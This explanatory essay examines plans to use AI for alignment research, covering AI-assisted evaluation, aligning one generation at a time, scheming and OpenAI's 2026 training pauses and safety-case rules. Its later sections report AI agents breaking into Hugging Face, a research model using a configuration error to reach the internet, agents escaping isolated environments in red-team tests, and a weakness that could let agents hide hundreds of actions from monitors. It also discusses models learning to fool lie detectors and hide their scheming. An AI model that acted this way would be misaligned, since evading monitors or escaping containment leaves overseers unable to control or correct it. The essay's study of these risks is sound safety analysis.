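Leike acknowledged in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they had been the focus of its research on supervising advanced AI for a good part of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had reliable answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

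Leike calls automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task, but he doesn't think developers have to solve the whole problem first. They can already measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision and the behaviour of released models. In other areas, they could write detailed scoring rules and revise them whenever agents found a way to cheat. If agents have poor judgement about which ideas are promising, developers could let them try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and have other agents repeat those experiments several times. He adds that researchers now spend only a very small part of their time on such judgement.

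That would save a lot of work, but the time a task takes is a poor measure of its importance. A researcher may choose a project in an afternoon and spend six months on it. Repeating an experiment is a good way to find flukes, but agents that all share a mistaken assumption will get the same misleading result each time.

Carlsmith proposes using automated experiments to improve how people judge everything else. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, which would give some evidence about how well it does on problems that people can't check.

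This would give developers a way to make progress before they have an alignment MVP. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building one won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that somebody would still have to combine the evidence into an argument that the system was safe, and that this is partly conceptual work.

#### Using AI to check AI

OpenAI's answer was AI-assisted evaluation. In his 2023 talk, Leike described it as a series of levels. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as confirming that a reported bug in a program is real. This assistant then helps them judge a harder task, such as writing the whole program, and they train a second assistant on that. Each new assistant helps them judge the next level. He thought even one or two levels beyond unaided human judgement might make a lot of alignment research possible.

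Leike proposed testing whether AI assistance helps evaluators by using deliberately flawed answers, like those his team had used to measure concealment. Researchers would show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI assistant, and measure how often they find the flaw. But he admitted that it would be hard to know when to trust the assistants. A model might learn to recognise tasks that nobody could check and do anything on those. It might also propose alignment methods that look good but have a fundamental flaw.

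Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking a judgement into smaller parts helps if each part is easier than the whole. Some parts will still be difficult, such as judging how much an experiment on one model says about another. Combining the parts is also hard. In a debate between two AI systems, one of the leading proposals, each side defends a claim by dividing it into steps that follow logically from one another. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another in unknown ways, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method handles this satisfactorily.

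#### Commercial pressure

Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that companies share this problem with alignment researchers. Companies want AI systems to design products, plan business strategy and find cures for cancer, and machines can't easily score that work either. Cheating and flattery also make AI less useful for capabilities research. Companies therefore have strong financial reasons to find better ways of judging AI work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods.

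A company can often accept methods that are right most of the time. If an AI recommends a bad product, the company loses money and tries something else, so it may never pay for the reliability that a safety assessment needs. A scheming system could also do honest work on cancer while sabotaging alignment research, so its success in medicine would be little evidence that its alignment research can be trusted.

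The solution might also come too late. Carlsmith thinks developers may automate capabilities research first, because it speeds up everything else, and leave fields such as biology until AI is already improving very quickly. By then, there might be little time left for alignment research, and the systems available to do it might be much more likely to scheme.

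## Whether the plan fails if there is no gap

If the critics are right, every system able to do useful alignment research can also do severe harm. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that in this case "we won't get much help from our own systems". It based this on two claims, which it linked with "in other words". The first is that a model able to speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than AGI, and the second is that the least capable models that can help with this research might already be too dangerous if misaligned.

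Two AI systems can both be dangerous without being equally hard to align. A badly built light aircraft can kill everybody on board, as a badly built airliner can, but a safe light aircraft is much easier to build than a safe airliner. Similarly, a research system that could shut down a power grid might be far easier to align than one that outperforms people at everything.

If the helper is as hard to align as the systems it is supposed to help with, OpenAI has to solve the problem it wanted help with before it can get any help. OpenAI can still use a helper that is merely dangerous, but has to align it properly first.

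A better reason than OpenAI's to link danger with difficulty is that developers learn to align models largely by trial and error. InstructGPT's made-up answers did little harm, so OpenAI could release it, see what went wrong and train it again. With a system that can attack power grids, some mistakes would do too much harm for developers to learn this way. How much this matters depends on the danger. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could still investigate, build a new test and try it on the next model. If a system escaped human control for good, developers could not try again.

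Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, expects developers to get many attempts. In *Transformer*, he argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. If he is right, a developer can survive some failures even with dangerous models.

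OpenAI's comparison with AGI causes a further problem. If a human-level alignment researcher would itself be an AGI, as Mowshowitz thinks, then it is by definition no easier to align than AGI. But this only slightly weakens the plan, because OpenAI wanted help with systems much more capable than that, so the relevant comparison is with superintelligence.

On that comparison, Carlsmith's argument favours the plan. He argues that an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, though the two could be equally hard. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP. The reverse may not hold, since people might be able to build the MVP but need its help with everything after it. He points out that most people already picture capabilities research this way. They imagine human researchers automating more and more of the work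 until AI systems can do the rest, rather than building a superintelligence directly.

### Aligning one generation at a time

The 2022 plan has human-level systems work with people to align "their own successors". Leike never proposed that people align a superintelligence directly. Instead, people and the first helper align a slightly more capable system, which helps align the next one, and so on. Each generation only has to align the next, so nobody has to find a method in advance that works at every level of capability.

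Chen and colleagues tried something like one of these steps by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model came close to the released version on an audit, but people had chosen which failures the audit measured.

The argument is strongest if each step is small. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it expected a fairly continuous transition to AGI, and warned that most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful if there were major jumps. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to see AGI as a sudden moment and no longer does.

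Even if capability grows smoothly, alignment could become much harder once people can no longer check a system's work directly. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond people. If so, success with several generations of weaker models would be limited evidence about the first model whose work people can't check.

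A slightly misaligned helper may also pass on its fault if it writes its successor's training data. If it designs the tests too, they may miss the fault. OpenAI described a version of this problem in 2022, writing that AI assistance with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

Suppose an aligned helper has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, and a misaligned helper always produces a misaligned one. After ten steps, there is only a 60% chance that the latest system is aligned. If people have separate tests that catch four out of five failures, and they repeat a step whenever they catch one, that chance rises to about 90%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why developers need checks that don't depend on the helper, such as an interpretability method that works on every generation rather than a test written by the previous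 generation.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports using the best available model as an automated alignment researcher, but objects to leaving the hard problems to it. Developers have to align this researcher too, which might require solving some of those problems first. That depends on the order in which the problems appear and on how early models become good at research. The post adds that people who haven't worked on a problem themselves will struggle to tell an AI what to do about it or judge its progress. In a race, the AI might also run out of time.

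### What a dangerous helper would require

A developer who relies on a system that could do severe harm needs good reason to think it isn't scheming. Carlsmith suggests that scheming might not arise by default in the systems people want to use, or that developers might detect and remove it. He also considers getting useful work from systems that may be scheming by limiting and checking what they do, though he finds this quite scary.

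The case that scheming won't arise by default is strongest for models that have mostly learned to predict text. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives only a 1–5% chance that this initial training alone will cause a catastrophic problem, down from 5–10% in early 2024. At that time, its author was most worried about later training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, and gave that a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Training a model to run a business for profit, for example, rewards it for gathering resources and influence, and a model that develops long-term goals may behave well during training so that developers don't change those goals.

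The post says developers had done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of existing models is weak evidence about it. A helper trained on separate experiments, as Leike suggested in 2023, might avoid the problem, but an automated researcher that runs its own projects for months might not.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train a model to be aligned. Developers can reward it for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks, but the result depends on how well the training covers the situations the model will meet. They can also build on the good behaviour the model has learned from text, but further training on very hard goals can teach it to distort its apparently good reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. So a model that isn't scheming after one stage of training might start later.

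Finding scheming has been fairly easy so far because misaligned models have often written their plans in their reasoning. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* predicts that more capable models will hide their scheming better. It suggests that looking inside a model may remain useful for longer than watching its behaviour, because a model that gets better at acting aligned doesn't necessarily get better at not thinking about its deception.

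Developers also have to preserve their evidence about whether a model is aligned. Leike told Wiblin that the methods used to align a model should be separate from the methods used to check its alignment. For example, if developers train a model against a lie detector until the detector stops going off, the model may have become honest or may have learned to fool the detector, and they can no longer use the detector to find out which.

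OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to examine some of these conditions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

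### Slowing down, enhanced people and AI without goals

If no dangerous helper can meet these conditions, developers could slow down while people do the research. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

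OpenAI made a broader proposal at the end of that month, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a new threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, but they left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

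Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A single number would also be a poor measure of dangerous abilities, which can improve unevenly, as Astra's did. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, and would base the first threshold on whether people can monitor the models.

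A six-week delay could give researchers time to fix a training environment, but probably not to replace automated research with human work. Carlsmith thinks that would require an unexpectedly easy problem, a long wait before powerful AI arrives or a sustained global slowdown. He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these.

Another option is to enhance human researchers. This interests Carlsmith mainly because enhanced people would probably have human-like values from the start, whereas an AI helper might not. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the worry that AI training produces a tangle of strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training and catastrophic behaviour elsewhere. An enhanced human could also be dangerous, but people have much more experience of human motives. The difficulty is that a child born from an embryo chosen for intelligence would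 need about twenty years to become a researcher. Whole brain emulation would avoid that wait, but nobody can do it yet, and Carlsmith thinks it might need a lot of help from AI.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build AI that doesn't act as an agent. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own. People could use it for research, including AI safety research, or ask it whether an agent's next action was likely to cause harm.

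A system with no goals has no reason to scheme, so it could be a much safer helper even if it knew enough to cause a disaster. But a criminal could still ask it how to make a pathogen. It might also be less useful than an agent, because someone else would have to run its experiments and decide what to ask next.

People might not leave such a system without goals for long. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, says of AI that isn't an agent, "We can and will make it an agent." Competition rewards companies for removing people who slow the work down, and it is not hard to write a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out. This objection is weaker inside a laboratory that controls access to its model and wants it only for research, because it depends on people not keeping the system in its safe form.

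### OpenAI after its models became dangerous

OpenAI has mostly responded to dangerous models by adding safeguards and pausing briefly. In August 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to attack its own research systems and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The large run restarted on 28 August.

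In September, OpenAI released Astra after deciding it was Critical, but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment while developing a model, so it also keeps models in isolated environments.

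#### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more lasting change, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

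The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. Discovering a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

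These rules deal with two of the problems with a dangerous helper. The dissent makes a whole team less likely to share an unexamined assumption, though it can't guarantee that anyone will find an error. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training, which preserves the reasoning as evidence. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the rules cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or by customers. The reviewers with a veto also work for a company that has much to lose from a delay.

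#### Whether OpenAI got help anyway

OpenAI got research help from its dangerous models, although it had inferred in 2022 that danger alone would prevent this. It declared that it had an automated research intern in the same week that it rated Astra Critical, and it kept using its models for research afterwards.

Some of the help even depended on the agents' ability to hack, which is a dangerous one. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be kept apart from. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

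OpenAI reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But in an earlier review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

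Finding security flaws is also among the easiest kinds of safety work to check. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, agents also have a job closer to alignment research, finding and repairing training environments that reward cheating. Both jobs can make the next generation of AI safer without an agent having to judge whether it is safe.

The help also doesn't show that using these models was safe. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general's use of the phrase is much broader than Carlsmith's, since OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

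Pausing also makes the plan harder to carry out. The September pause covered internal use of OpenAI's frontier models as well as their training, so it limited the research help the company could get from them. If OpenAI has to stop using its best models whenever they seem dangerous, people and weaker systems will have to do more of the research at those times.
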